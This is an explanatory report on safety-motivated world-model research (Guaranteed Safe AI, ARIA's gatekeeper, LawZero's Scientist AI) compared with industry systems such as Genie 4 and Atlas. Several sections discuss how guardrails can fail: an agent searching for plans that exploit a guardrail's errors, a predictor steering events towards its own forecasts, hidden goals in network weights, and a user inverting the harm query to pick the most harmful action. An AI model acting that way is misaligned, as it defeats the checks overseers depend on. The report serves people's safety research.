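# Does safety-motivated research on world models make a difference when industry already invests heavily in them?

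## What is being asked, and why does industry's investment matter?

A world model is a system that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. In 1943, before AI was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds carry working models of the world and use them to predict events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea from Craik to Dyna, Richard Sutton's design from around 1990, which combines learning a model, planning with it and acting on the plan in a single loop.

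Companies now build world models to train robots, test self-driving cars and generate scenes that a user can walk through. Far fewer researchers build them for safety. They hope to use a good enough predictor to check what an AI agent (a system that picks actions in pursuit of goals) is about to do, and stop it when harm looks likely. Some hope to replace dangerous agents with safer ones built around such a predictor.

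Industry and safety researchers are both working on what they call world models, but with very different budgets. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Tencent are all investing heavily in them, according to Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview with three authors of a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute. This raises the question of whether the safety researchers' share matters at all. Some critics fear that the safety research brings dangerous agents closer, while its supporters think it will make AI safer, and both assume that it makes a difference.

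### What a world model computes

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from the results of its actions, supplies the technical definition. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: every object, its position, its speed. A world model is then a conditional probability distribution,

p(next state | state, action),

which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.

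Take a robot that has to slide a cup across a table to a mark near the far edge. It can push gently or firmly. Suppose its world model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Action | Cup reaches the mark | Cup stops short | Cup falls off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Firm push | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

To choose a push, the robot also needs a score for each result. Suppose the designer gives 1 for reaching the mark, 0 for stopping short and −10 for breaking the cup. The gentle push then has an expected score of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and the firm push 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the robot pushes gently. If the designer forgot to score a broken cup, the expected scores would be 0.80 and 0.90, and the robot would push firmly.

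We can add a guardrail, which estimates the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if that chance is above some threshold. With the threshold at 5%, the guardrail stops the firm push and allows the gentle one, even if the designer forgot about breakages. The guardrail uses the same table as the planner. The table contains no goal or risk limit, since those are set by the scores and the threshold, so improving it improves both the planner and the guardrail. Dual use here means that one technique serves both safety and the building of more capable agents.

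Unlike the robot in the example, a real robot never sees the state directly and has to infer it from observations such as camera images. The probabilities it uses could also be wrong. If the table is wet and the gentle push actually sends the cup over the edge one time in five, both the planner and the guardrail will be wrong.

### Three things under one name

In the startup World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), founder Fei-Fei Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Here, the term covers three kinds of system.

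Most of industry's work concerns learned simulators. Some simulate scenes, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a navigable environment frame by frame as the user moves through it. Others, such as the Dreamer family, compress what the agent observes into a latent state, a compact internal summary, and predict how that state will change. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, treats turning the state back into images as optional. Another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), sets a stricter standard, under which generating plausible video is not enough to qualify as a world model. For example, a video generator might show the cup reaching its target whichever push the robot proposed, which would not help the robot choose a push.

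A formal world model is a description written in mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the model, or at least bounds the probability that it does. For the cup, the model might consist of equations of motion with a range of possible values for friction, and the verifier would try to show that the gentle push keeps the cup on the table for every value in the range. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, uses "world model" in this sense.

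In the remaining sense, a world model predicts whether statements about the world are true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true in that context. The statement could be "the cup will fall if the robot pushes it firmly", and a good answer would be 0.08. This predictor is the core of Scientist AI, a safety research plan that Yoshua Bengio leads. An earlier paper from the same plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), used "world model" only for the part that generates explanatory theories from observations, while a separate inference machine turned the theories into probabilities. This kind of model has a wider reach than the others because its questions are put in words. One can ask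 it whether an email will mislead its reader, for which no physics simulator exists.

All of these can fill in the cup table, but they differ in what else they provide. A robot can practice millions of times in a simulator, while an auditor can inspect the assumptions of a formal model. Funding work on one of them may therefore do little for the others.

### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

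The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This can be much smaller than what the work visibly achieves. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Her job is competitive, and if she had turned it down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine. Her counterfactual impact is therefore one life a week.

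Counterfactual impact can also be negative. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR, saving the patient but damaging their spine. The paramedics would have saved the patient without the injury, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the injury, even though they appear to have saved a life.

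Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same work anyway, and how soon. Timing matters more in research than in Sophie's case, because a charity has one post that either she or somebody else fills, while a discovery can come sooner or later. If a safety group publishes a method in March and a company would have found it independently in September, the group has brought the method forward by six months, an interval this report calls the time shift. 80,000 Hours concludes that in crowded areas somebody else would probably have done the work soon afterwards, and world models have become a crowded area.

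### Four outcomes that the work could change

A time shift measures only a change in the date when some capability arrives. Safety-motivated research, meaning work that people choose mainly because they expect it to reduce risks from AI, could make a difference without changing that date.

Safety-motivated research could change which design prevails. Two robots may arrive in the same year and push cups equally well, but one has a predictor that an engineer can inspect separately, while the other's predictions are buried inside a single network. Once factories and regulators have built around one design, switching is expensive. Amy Zegart, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, told Stanford HAI that changing course on world models generally becomes much harder after proprietary systems are embedded in infrastructure and military operations.

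Safety-motivated research could also change who obtains the technique. A method that anyone can download has different consequences from one that stays inside a company, even if both are developed at the same time. Stanford HAI's brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) warns that by making capable autonomous systems cheaper, world models could let less-resourced entrants gain military advantage. But Li points out to Stanford HAI that the training data has to come from operating physical machines, which favours a few rich firms, so a published method does not much help readers who lack the data to run it.

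Research can also affect how safe the resulting technology is. Zegart describes a self-driving car that learns in a simulated city and then takes its safety test in the same simulation. If the simulation underestimates how slippery wet roads are, the car learns to drive too fast in rain and still passes. A researcher who found that error, or persuaded the company to test against an independent model, would make the car less likely to kill someone without making the technology arrive sooner or spreading it to anyone new.

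These outcomes can conflict. A group that publishes an excellent guardrail with all its code may make the leading systems safer, but may also give a better predictor to people who will use it without the guardrail.

### The argument from industry's investment

The case for thinking that safety researchers hardly matter here can be put in four steps:

1. Industry is pursuing the same goal as the safety researchers.
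2. Industry has far more resources.
3. So the result would arrive at nearly the same time without the safety researchers.
4. So a safety researcher's contribution changes little.

The claim about resources is the easiest to accept. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. He expected government money to bring the total into the hundreds of millions, but said this would still be "peanuts" compared with what the leading AI companies have.

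Step 3 holds only if, besides the difference in budgets, money produces progress at roughly the same rate in industry as in the small group, and the small group isn't supplying something everyone else is missing. A company with a thousand engineers will finish most engineering work before a team of twenty does, but it may go years without trying an idea that none of its engineers has a reason to try.

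The move from step 3 to step 4 also has a gap. Even if the date is fixed, that doesn't determine the technology's design, who gets it or how safe it is. The conclusion "changes little" requires assuming that these are also fixed or that they depend only on the date, and people who make the argument seldom defend either assumption.

A person's impact can still be large after accounting for replaceability. 80,000 Hours, which helped popularise replaceability arguments and later apologised for having sometimes presented them too simply, notes in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) that such an argument establishes only that a person's true impact is less than it appears. If the true impact is half the apparent one, a large benefit or harm is still large.

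That last remark matters because the argument applies to both the harms and the benefits of the research. The fear that safety-motivated world models could help build agents is reasonable. Bengio accepts that an honest predictor can be turned into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action with the highest probability. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system. A defender of the research can reply that companies are building agents anyway and the research would help them very little. But the same reasoning suggests it would also do little for safety. In its career advice, 80,000 Hours considers it a mistake to dismiss the harm in a job because someone else would do it, and a separate mistake to dismiss the good for the same reason.

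If others would have produced the same share of a project's good and harm anyway, the project matters less, but this doesn't change whether it does more good than harm. Suppose a project would do 5 units of good and 3 units of harm if nobody else were working on the problem, and others would have produced 90% of both anyway. The good shrinks to 0.5 and the harm to 0.3, so the project matters a tenth as much but is still worth doing.

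Industry's investment can change whether a project does more good than harm if others would have produced different shares of the good and the harm anyway. If a project would produce 5 units of good and 3 of harm, and others would have produced 20% of that good and 90% of that harm, the project adds 4 units of good and 0.3 of harm. With the percentages swapped, it adds 0.5 of good and 2.4 of harm. Anyone who uses industry's investment to excuse the risks while still claiming the benefits therefore has to show that the agent-building part of the work is more replaceable than the safety part. That may well be true, since companies have obvious reasons to want better agents, but it has to be shown case by case. Anyone making this argument also has to accept that industry and the safety researchers are not after quite the same thing.

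### Is it the same goal?

The weakest premise is that safety researchers and industry have the same goal. This might mean that both want to predict accurately what actions lead to, or that both want a predictor with the particular properties that would make it trustworthy as a check. The argument works only if the second is true, but most of the evidence for the premise supports only the first.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), by Jie Zou, who works on safety assurance at the University of York, argues that the objectives of assurance are not necessarily those of prediction. Assurance means building justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its setting. A model may predict collisions well from past driving while its operating limits and safety constraints remain unstated. The intended user also differs. Yann LeCun, who left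 Meta to start a world-model company, described a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). A guardrail predicts the consequences of another system's actions, and that system may be one that nobody trusts.

There is also a serious case that industry will build world models without safety-motivated research. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to perform well across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover the model from the agent's behaviour. A company that builds general agents therefore builds a world model too, whether or not it intends to. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that his proposed Scientist AI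 would use the same neural networks and training techniques as current systems, with a different training objective and differently processed data, and that it might even be more capable. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if this were so, companies would already be investing in the approach. Bengio answered that they did not yet understand it, partly because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small changes to current methods.

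If Bengio is right about what the companies are focusing on, they could take years to build his predictor, even if their current work is leading to equally good predictions. But if his predictor would be more capable, as he argues, the companies have a commercial reason to develop it themselves.

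## What kinds of world model do safety researchers build?

An engineer who wants to use a world model to check an AI agent needs a reason to trust the model's predictions. Accuracy on past data is a weak reason, because the agent may propose something that has never happened before. One group of safety researchers responds by writing the model in mathematics, so that people can inspect its assumptions and a computer can prove things from it. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, wants to learn the model from text, using a training process that never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Safety-minded researchers at Google DeepMind have instead worked on theory and proved that certain capable agents must contain a world model. Their theorems are relevant to LawZero's hope of building a powerful predictor without building an agent.

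### A proof before every action

In their 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the design to four objects:

- The policy π is the AI whose safety is in doubt. It takes everything observed and done so far and returns probabilities for the next action.
- The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next.
- The safety specification ψ gives each pairing of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, for example the probability that nobody gets hurt.
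- The verifier V computes that number or bounds it.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls in a permitted range, which should ideally come out of public deliberation.

The cup table in the previous section needed only one distribution for each push, but some models need a set of them. A single distribution can express the uncertainty of a coin toss but not ignorance about whether the coin is fair, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. If the model returns a set, the proof has to hold for every distribution in it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because they doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They remark that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. The world model therefore lists everything a bystander might do, and the proof has to cover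 all of it.

The policy can stay as opaque as today's neural networks because the verifier checks its outputs before they reach the world. This approach assumes that an environment is often simpler than a policy that does well in it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well may be too complex for anyone to understand.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned its Safeguarded AI programme around a "gatekeeper", though it changed the plan in 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the gatekeeper as an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It would allow an action only if there was a proof that the chance of harm was below a bound. The first part of the programme was to build a language and platform for writing world models and checking proofs.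 The second was to use frontier AI to help experts write the models, and to train autonomous systems that the gatekeeper could verify. The third was to deploy such a system in a critical setting.

We can now apply this method to the cup from earlier, which has one metre of table in front of it. If the cup leaves the robot's hand at speed v, it slides v²/(2μg) metres, where μ measures the friction between cup and table and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The engineers are confident that μ lies between 0.2 (a wet table) and 0.3 (a dry one).

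| Push | Speed | Slide on a dry table | Slide on a wet table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1.7 m/s | 0.49 m | 0.74 m | Proof found, push admitted |
| Firm | 2.1 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.13 m | No proof, push blocked |

The slide gets shorter as friction rises, so the verifier only has to check the lowest friction in the range. The verifier blocks the firm push even if wet tables are rare, because the model doesn't assign probabilities to values in the range.

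The range could also be wrong, for example if somebody spills oil. Suppose the engineers estimate the chance of this at no more than ε = 0.001 per push. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a guarantee over n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. That bound is 0.9503 for 51 pushes and 0.9493 for 52, so if the permitted chance of harm is 5%, the gatekeeper can allow at most 51 gentle pushes. To allow 10,000, the engineers would need to reduce ε to about five in a million. The proof took one line of algebra, so nearly all the remaining work is making the world model reliable.

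Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Level | World model | For the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A robot trained on past pushes |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | A network that generates a video of each push |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against known science | A network that proposes laws of motion and gives real weight to the textbook ones |
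| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations of sliding that a physicist has checked |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics | The same equations, with a proof that they follow from deeper laws |
| 5 | None; the guarantee holds in every possible world | A proof that the software never orders a fast push, whatever the table is like |

Most of industry's learned simulators would be at level 1, and making them more realistic doesn't raise their level. Industry's language models might help more. The paper proposes having them write world models as programs that people could read and audit. Such programs could reach level 3 or possibly 4.

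One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Hand-written models already work for aircraft controllers, where engineers know the operating environment, but an economy is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the AI systems they fear most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems can exist, sufficiently accurate world models can too. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous agent, in a form nobody can read, so the gatekeeper could not use it.

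### Learning from claims without repeating them

LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to answer questions in ordinary language, so it has to learn from human writing. Some of that writing is dishonest, flattering or meant to serve the writer's own ends, and a system that learns to continue it learns to write the same way.

Bengio and colleagues start by rewriting the data so that each statement is true whether or not its source was right, a step they call contextualisation. For a Flat Earth Society page, for example, the dataset would record that the society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward, and would treat the claim itself as an open hypothesis. Only direct measurements, program results and proven statements enter as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, with its source and date.

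The predictor Q(y | x), which estimates the probability that statement y is true in context x, then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before seeing any data, and Dₙ is the dataset of n rewritten records. For example, a shop's website says that a mug is shatterproof. Suppose that 30% of such mugs really are, and that shops make the claim for 95% of the mugs that are shatterproof and 60% of those that aren't. The probability that this mug is shatterproof is then

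(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.40.

A language model trained to imitate shop websites would learn to write that a mug is shatterproof, whereas an ideal Scientist AI would give a probability that the mug is actually shatterproof, such as 40%.

Most of the statements that matter never appear in the data as facts, so the predictor can't be trained on them directly. LawZero therefore adds a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might explain the data. When the data contain a claim, one proposal must be that the claim is true. If a shop made the claim about a mug, another proposal might be that the shop says the same about all its mugs. The predictor assigns probabilities to the proposals, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the proposals explain the data. To answer a question, the system can give the predictor's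 immediate estimate or average over several sets of proposed explanations. Averaging is slower but leaves a chain of reasoning that people can read.

The predictor may not learn what "is true" means in areas where it has only seen people's claims. A widespread myth is a hard case, because "this is true" and "people repeat this" explain many of the same sentences. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favor explanations based on facts, since a single fact can explain statements by many people in many settings and must also fit the measurements, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They also concede that they have only partly addressed the possibility that a network contains knowledge that it never expresses in words.

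### Training with no stake in the outcome

A forecast can change what it forecasts. If a respected system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. If its developers repeatedly reward the system for having been right, training will favour systems whose answers push events towards whatever they predicted, even if nobody intends this.

LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, which never selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. The dataset is fixed before training starts, and the training objective has its minimum only at the posterior Pₙ. Developers may use only measurements on the fixed data to choose between saved versions of the network. They can add what they later observe after an answer is given as an ordinary record for a future training run. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences,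 including those of its own answers.

The formal definition uses a symmetry, which is a relabelling of the possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. The training process must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right along a line, and each published forecast nudges its next step. A consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the number towards +5 on one side of zero has to pull equally hard towards −5 on the other side, so it can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say the property is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour.

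Ordinary code, which the paper calls the scaffold, controls what happens to the predictor's answers. Before releasing an answer, it gets two probabilities of some harm H from the predictor, one if the answer is released and one if it isn't. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α. With α = 1, the scaffold releases an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.70, but withholds one that raises it from 1% to 8%, an increase of 2.15. This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That assumption fails when someone asks what to do about a swallowed poison, and the paper says that such cases need a separate analysis.

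### What the safety bound proves

Training starts from a random network and produces many imperfect predictors as it moves towards the posterior, which it never quite reaches. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns these predictors. They define a predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit.

The theorem groups predictors into bands with about the same loss, which is their score on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is a cap on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

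probability of having a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The bound holds within each band, so it also holds for the average over all bands. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on R and C being small, but according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

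The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot slowly harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns of conversation for each, and its guardrail would have to wrongly pass all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

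The paper gives this number only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But it's hard to see why the mistakes would be anything like independent. A predictor with a single blind spot about gradual persuasion could get all 10,000 turns wrong for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had that blind spot, R would be at least 0.01. The paper acknowledges more generally, in an appendix, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the training objective barely penalises the harmful errors.

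The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a cap on C and does not prove it.

Even if both are small, the guarantee has limits. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't help with hazards the data contain too little information about. The argument also has to assume that the guardrail would be good enough with a perfect predictor, because many releases that each add a little risk could add up to a lot. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off errors, adversarial queries or agents built on top of the predictor. Researchers could test at least part of the argument by training many networks and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding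 many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none wouldn't confirm it.

### What exists so far

Very little of the Scientist AI exists as a working system. The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and it reports no trained predictor. It says the real predictor should not start from an existing language model, although fine-tuning one on contextualised data could provide early evidence. LawZero's *Research* lists papers, including one that found that existing language models can detect tampering with their internal activations, but no released Scientist AI.

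Some components are more developed. Dalrymple and colleagues cite neural networks that sample causal models roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, which is a small version of what LawZero needs. Formal verification is a mature field, but in 2024 proving even simple properties of software required specialists, who were scarce. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI trained only on mathematics and code to take over much of that work. Neither group demonstrated in these papers a world model broad enough to judge the actions of a general-purpose agent.

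### Which agents must contain a world model

The DeepMind researchers start with agents and work out what those agents must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that keep performing well when their surroundings change. A causal model records what causes what, as well as what tends to occur together. A falling barometer goes with rain, but turning the needle by hand won't make it rain, so an agent that has learned only the correlation will make wrong predictions when somebody moves the needle.

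Their main theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, has no effect on the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent decides optimally after every "local intervention", a change to one variable that ignores the values of the others, and after every random mixture of such changes.

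For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the complete causal model of what affects its score, and the exceptions depend on finely tuned coincidences.

The method finds the point where an agent's decision changes. For example, an agent might gain a point for carrying an umbrella in the rain and lose a point for carrying one when it's dry. We tell it that with probability q somebody will make it rain, and that otherwise the weather will take its natural course. If r is the natural chance of rain, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r, and the agent should start carrying the umbrella when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then r must be 0.2. So we can infer a 20% natural chance of rain from the agent's choices, without asking it for a forecast. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the method recovers an approximate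 model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

*General agents contain world models* covers agents whose actions do change the environment, and asks that they handle many goals in one environment instead of one goal in many. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, at least two available actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must cope with goals made of up to n steps in sequence, where n is at least 2, and its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its behaviour then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

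√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The extraction again relies on the agent's choices. One could have the agent push the cup firmly a hundred times and choose between two goals, that the cup falls at most k times or that it falls more than k times. Each goal would require a different first move, which would reveal the agent's choice. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so if its choice switches at k = 8, the chance of a fall is about 8%.

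The 2025 paper tests this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. A companion theorem shows that an agent that only pursues immediate results need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities. The 2025 proof covers only environments that the agent can observe fully. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the harder case of partially observable environments.

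*General agents contain world models* suggests that if people can't write an accurate enough world model themselves, perhaps they could extract one from a capable agent and use it to check that agent's plans. This would answer the worry that the only good model might be inside the dangerous system. But the error bound is loosest, relative to the true probability, for rare accidents, where a guardrail most needs accuracy. For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 4 percentage points if the true chance of an accident is 8%. If the true chance is 1%, the error can be as large as 1.5 points, so the extracted model might not distinguish a push that breaks one cup in a hundred from a push that never breaks any. According to the paper, agents need not learn about rare transitions.

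### Does prediction bring agency with it?

Both results show that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model. They don't show that a system with a good world model must have goals, so they don't rule out LawZero's hope.

But Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a correct causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any score that depends on the model's variables. Small errors in the model make the policy worse in proportion. The model doesn't need its own goals, because the user supplies one.

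*General agents contain world models* adds that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. So if a safety group built an accurate and general predictor, it would have done a hard part of building a general agent. The predictor would be less useful to a company whose general agents already contain such a model than to someone who has no such agent. The paper also gives advice that agent builders can use directly. Since a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, they have more reason to build one explicitly.

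### From predictor to planner

LawZero describes agency as having three ingredients: intelligence, goals, and the means to act. It wants as much intelligence as possible while limiting the other two. Anyone with access to the predictor can add goals and the means to act back in, using the method that Bengio accepts would work. For each available action a, the user queries the predictor for Q(G | situation, do(a)), where G is a goal such as "the cup reaches the mark" and "do" marks the action as imposed from outside. The user then carries out the action with the highest probability, records what happens, and repeats the process.

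A programmer could write this loop in a few lines. The guardrail runs almost the same query, with a harm H in place of G. A malicious user could leave the guardrail's query unchanged and carry out whichever action scores highest for H.

Checking every possible plan becomes impractical as plans get longer. With ten possible moves at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, so the user needs something to propose promising ones. An ordinary language model could suggest a thousand plans for the predictor to rank.

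This kind of search also favors plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose all thousand plans have a 10% chance of success, and the predictor rates 990 of them correctly but gives the other ten a 95% chance. The planner will pick one of those ten, even though 99% of the predictor's ratings are correct. So a predictor that does well on ordinary questions may work poorly for planning.

That is only partly reassuring, because a guardrail faces the same difficulty. An agent that searches for plans the guardrail will pass is searching for the guardrail's mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their proof. If LawZero makes its predictor accurate enough to withstand that search, it will also make the predictor a better planner. This is a stronger form of dual use than shared code, because accuracy under search is among the properties that guardrails and planners both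 need most.

Formal world models have the same property. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an automated planner can use one to produce plans that both reach a goal and satisfy the safety specification. They consider this an advantage, and it is one as long as whoever runs the planner keeps the specification. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes recent industry systems that already blur the boundary between predicting the world and generating actions.

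### Why LawZero goes ahead

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges in its abstract that the guarantees don't rule out such use. The paper adds that a scaffold could call on both an untrusted agent and LawZero's guardrail, and that the combination might be an agent even though the predictor is not. It says that agentic extensions are "precisely the directions of current research".

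LawZero's main reason is that others are building agents anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls it pragmatic to put trustworthy guardrails on such agents if society goes ahead with them despite the risks. It also proposes using the Scientist AI to speed up scientific research and to help build superintelligent systems more safely than agents could, which is the use most likely to bring powerful AI closer.

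Bengio and colleagues also respond to the objection that a system that never acts would lose out to systems that do. They would supply any agency needed through the scaffold, where people can read and audit the goals. In current systems, they argue, training can hide goals in the network's weights that nobody chose and nobody may notice. LawZero also sees no trade-off between safety and accuracy, because in its design the same honesty makes the predictor useful and deception unlikely.

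The argument about readable goals is good when people use LawZero's scaffold, but it doesn't cover someone who obtains the predictor and writes their own scaffold, so its strength depends on who gets access to the predictor. The argument from other people's agents depends on the companies building those agents adopting the guardrail and having nothing equally good of their own.

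## How much does industry invest, and in what?

LawZero's guardrail would matter less if companies already had predictors that could do its job. Only some of the work behind their current world models would help someone build a guardrail, so a comparison of budgets has to start with what each budget funds.

### Genie 4 and the agents inside it

Google DeepMind previewed Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). A user describes a scene or supplies a picture, then moves through the scene with the keyboard while the model generates what comes into view. The user can also type in changes, such as rain or a new character. Three weeks later, Google opened the model to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

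In Genie 4, Google's video generator Gemini Omni makes the scene look realistic, and a reasoning model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, keeps the frames consistent with one another, according to *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026). If the user asks for a complicated event, the reasoning model splits it into steps, checks the frames as they arrive and revises the steps when the user intervenes.

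DeepMind also gave SIMA, its AI agent that carries out instructions in virtual environments, goals to pursue inside Genie 3's worlds. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Genie 3 received the agent's actions but not its goals. This keeps predictions separate from goals, as the cup table kept predictions separate from scores, so in principle an overseer could use such a simulator as easily as an agent could. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists training agents like SIMA as a possible application and calls realistic environments a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence. It doesn't mention checking another system's plans before they run.

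In DeepMind's robotics experiments, an engineer might ask for footage of a robot arm soldering two car parts together. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship reasoning model, turns the request into dozens of detailed prompts, and Genie 4 renders them as video. Developers can then use the video to train a robot's controller.

This is a sensible way to make training footage, but it would be a poor safety check. Deutscher quotes the DeepMind team as writing that Gemini reviews incoming frames to "verify that each step succeeded". An engineer deciding whether to allow the firm push needs to see the 8% of cases in which the cup falls. If another model is steering the simulation towards the requested result, those cases are the most likely to be missing.

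Genie 4 also can't run for long. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, while DeepMind's product page gives "around a minute of continuous interaction". According to the same page, objects can drift or change, interactions between several agents remain a research problem, and the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. So it may be able to simulate a robot clearing a table, but not a shift in a warehouse full of people.

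### Atlas and Cosmos

World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's startup, introduced its newest model, Atlas, on 1 September 2026. *Atlas* (2026) describes it as an "autoregressive diffusion transformer" trained on text, images, video and 3D data. An autoregressive model generates each piece of its output from what came before, and a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps. Atlas also attaches every input picture to a position in three-dimensional space, so a user can ask for the view from any other position.

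In one demonstration, World Labs gave Atlas a single ground-level photo of a garden and asked for a view from the air. Atlas showed the garden correctly but made up everything around it. Adding a second photo corrected the cottage next to the garden, and a third corrected the main house. World Labs says that two or three photos are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and that robot developers can use Atlas to turn footage of a real place into a simulation.

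An overseer would need to know which parts of the reconstruction came from the photos and which parts Atlas filled in, but both look equally real in the picture. Also, most of the demonstrations show what a place looks like from another viewpoint, which is a different problem from predicting what happens when somebody pushes an object.

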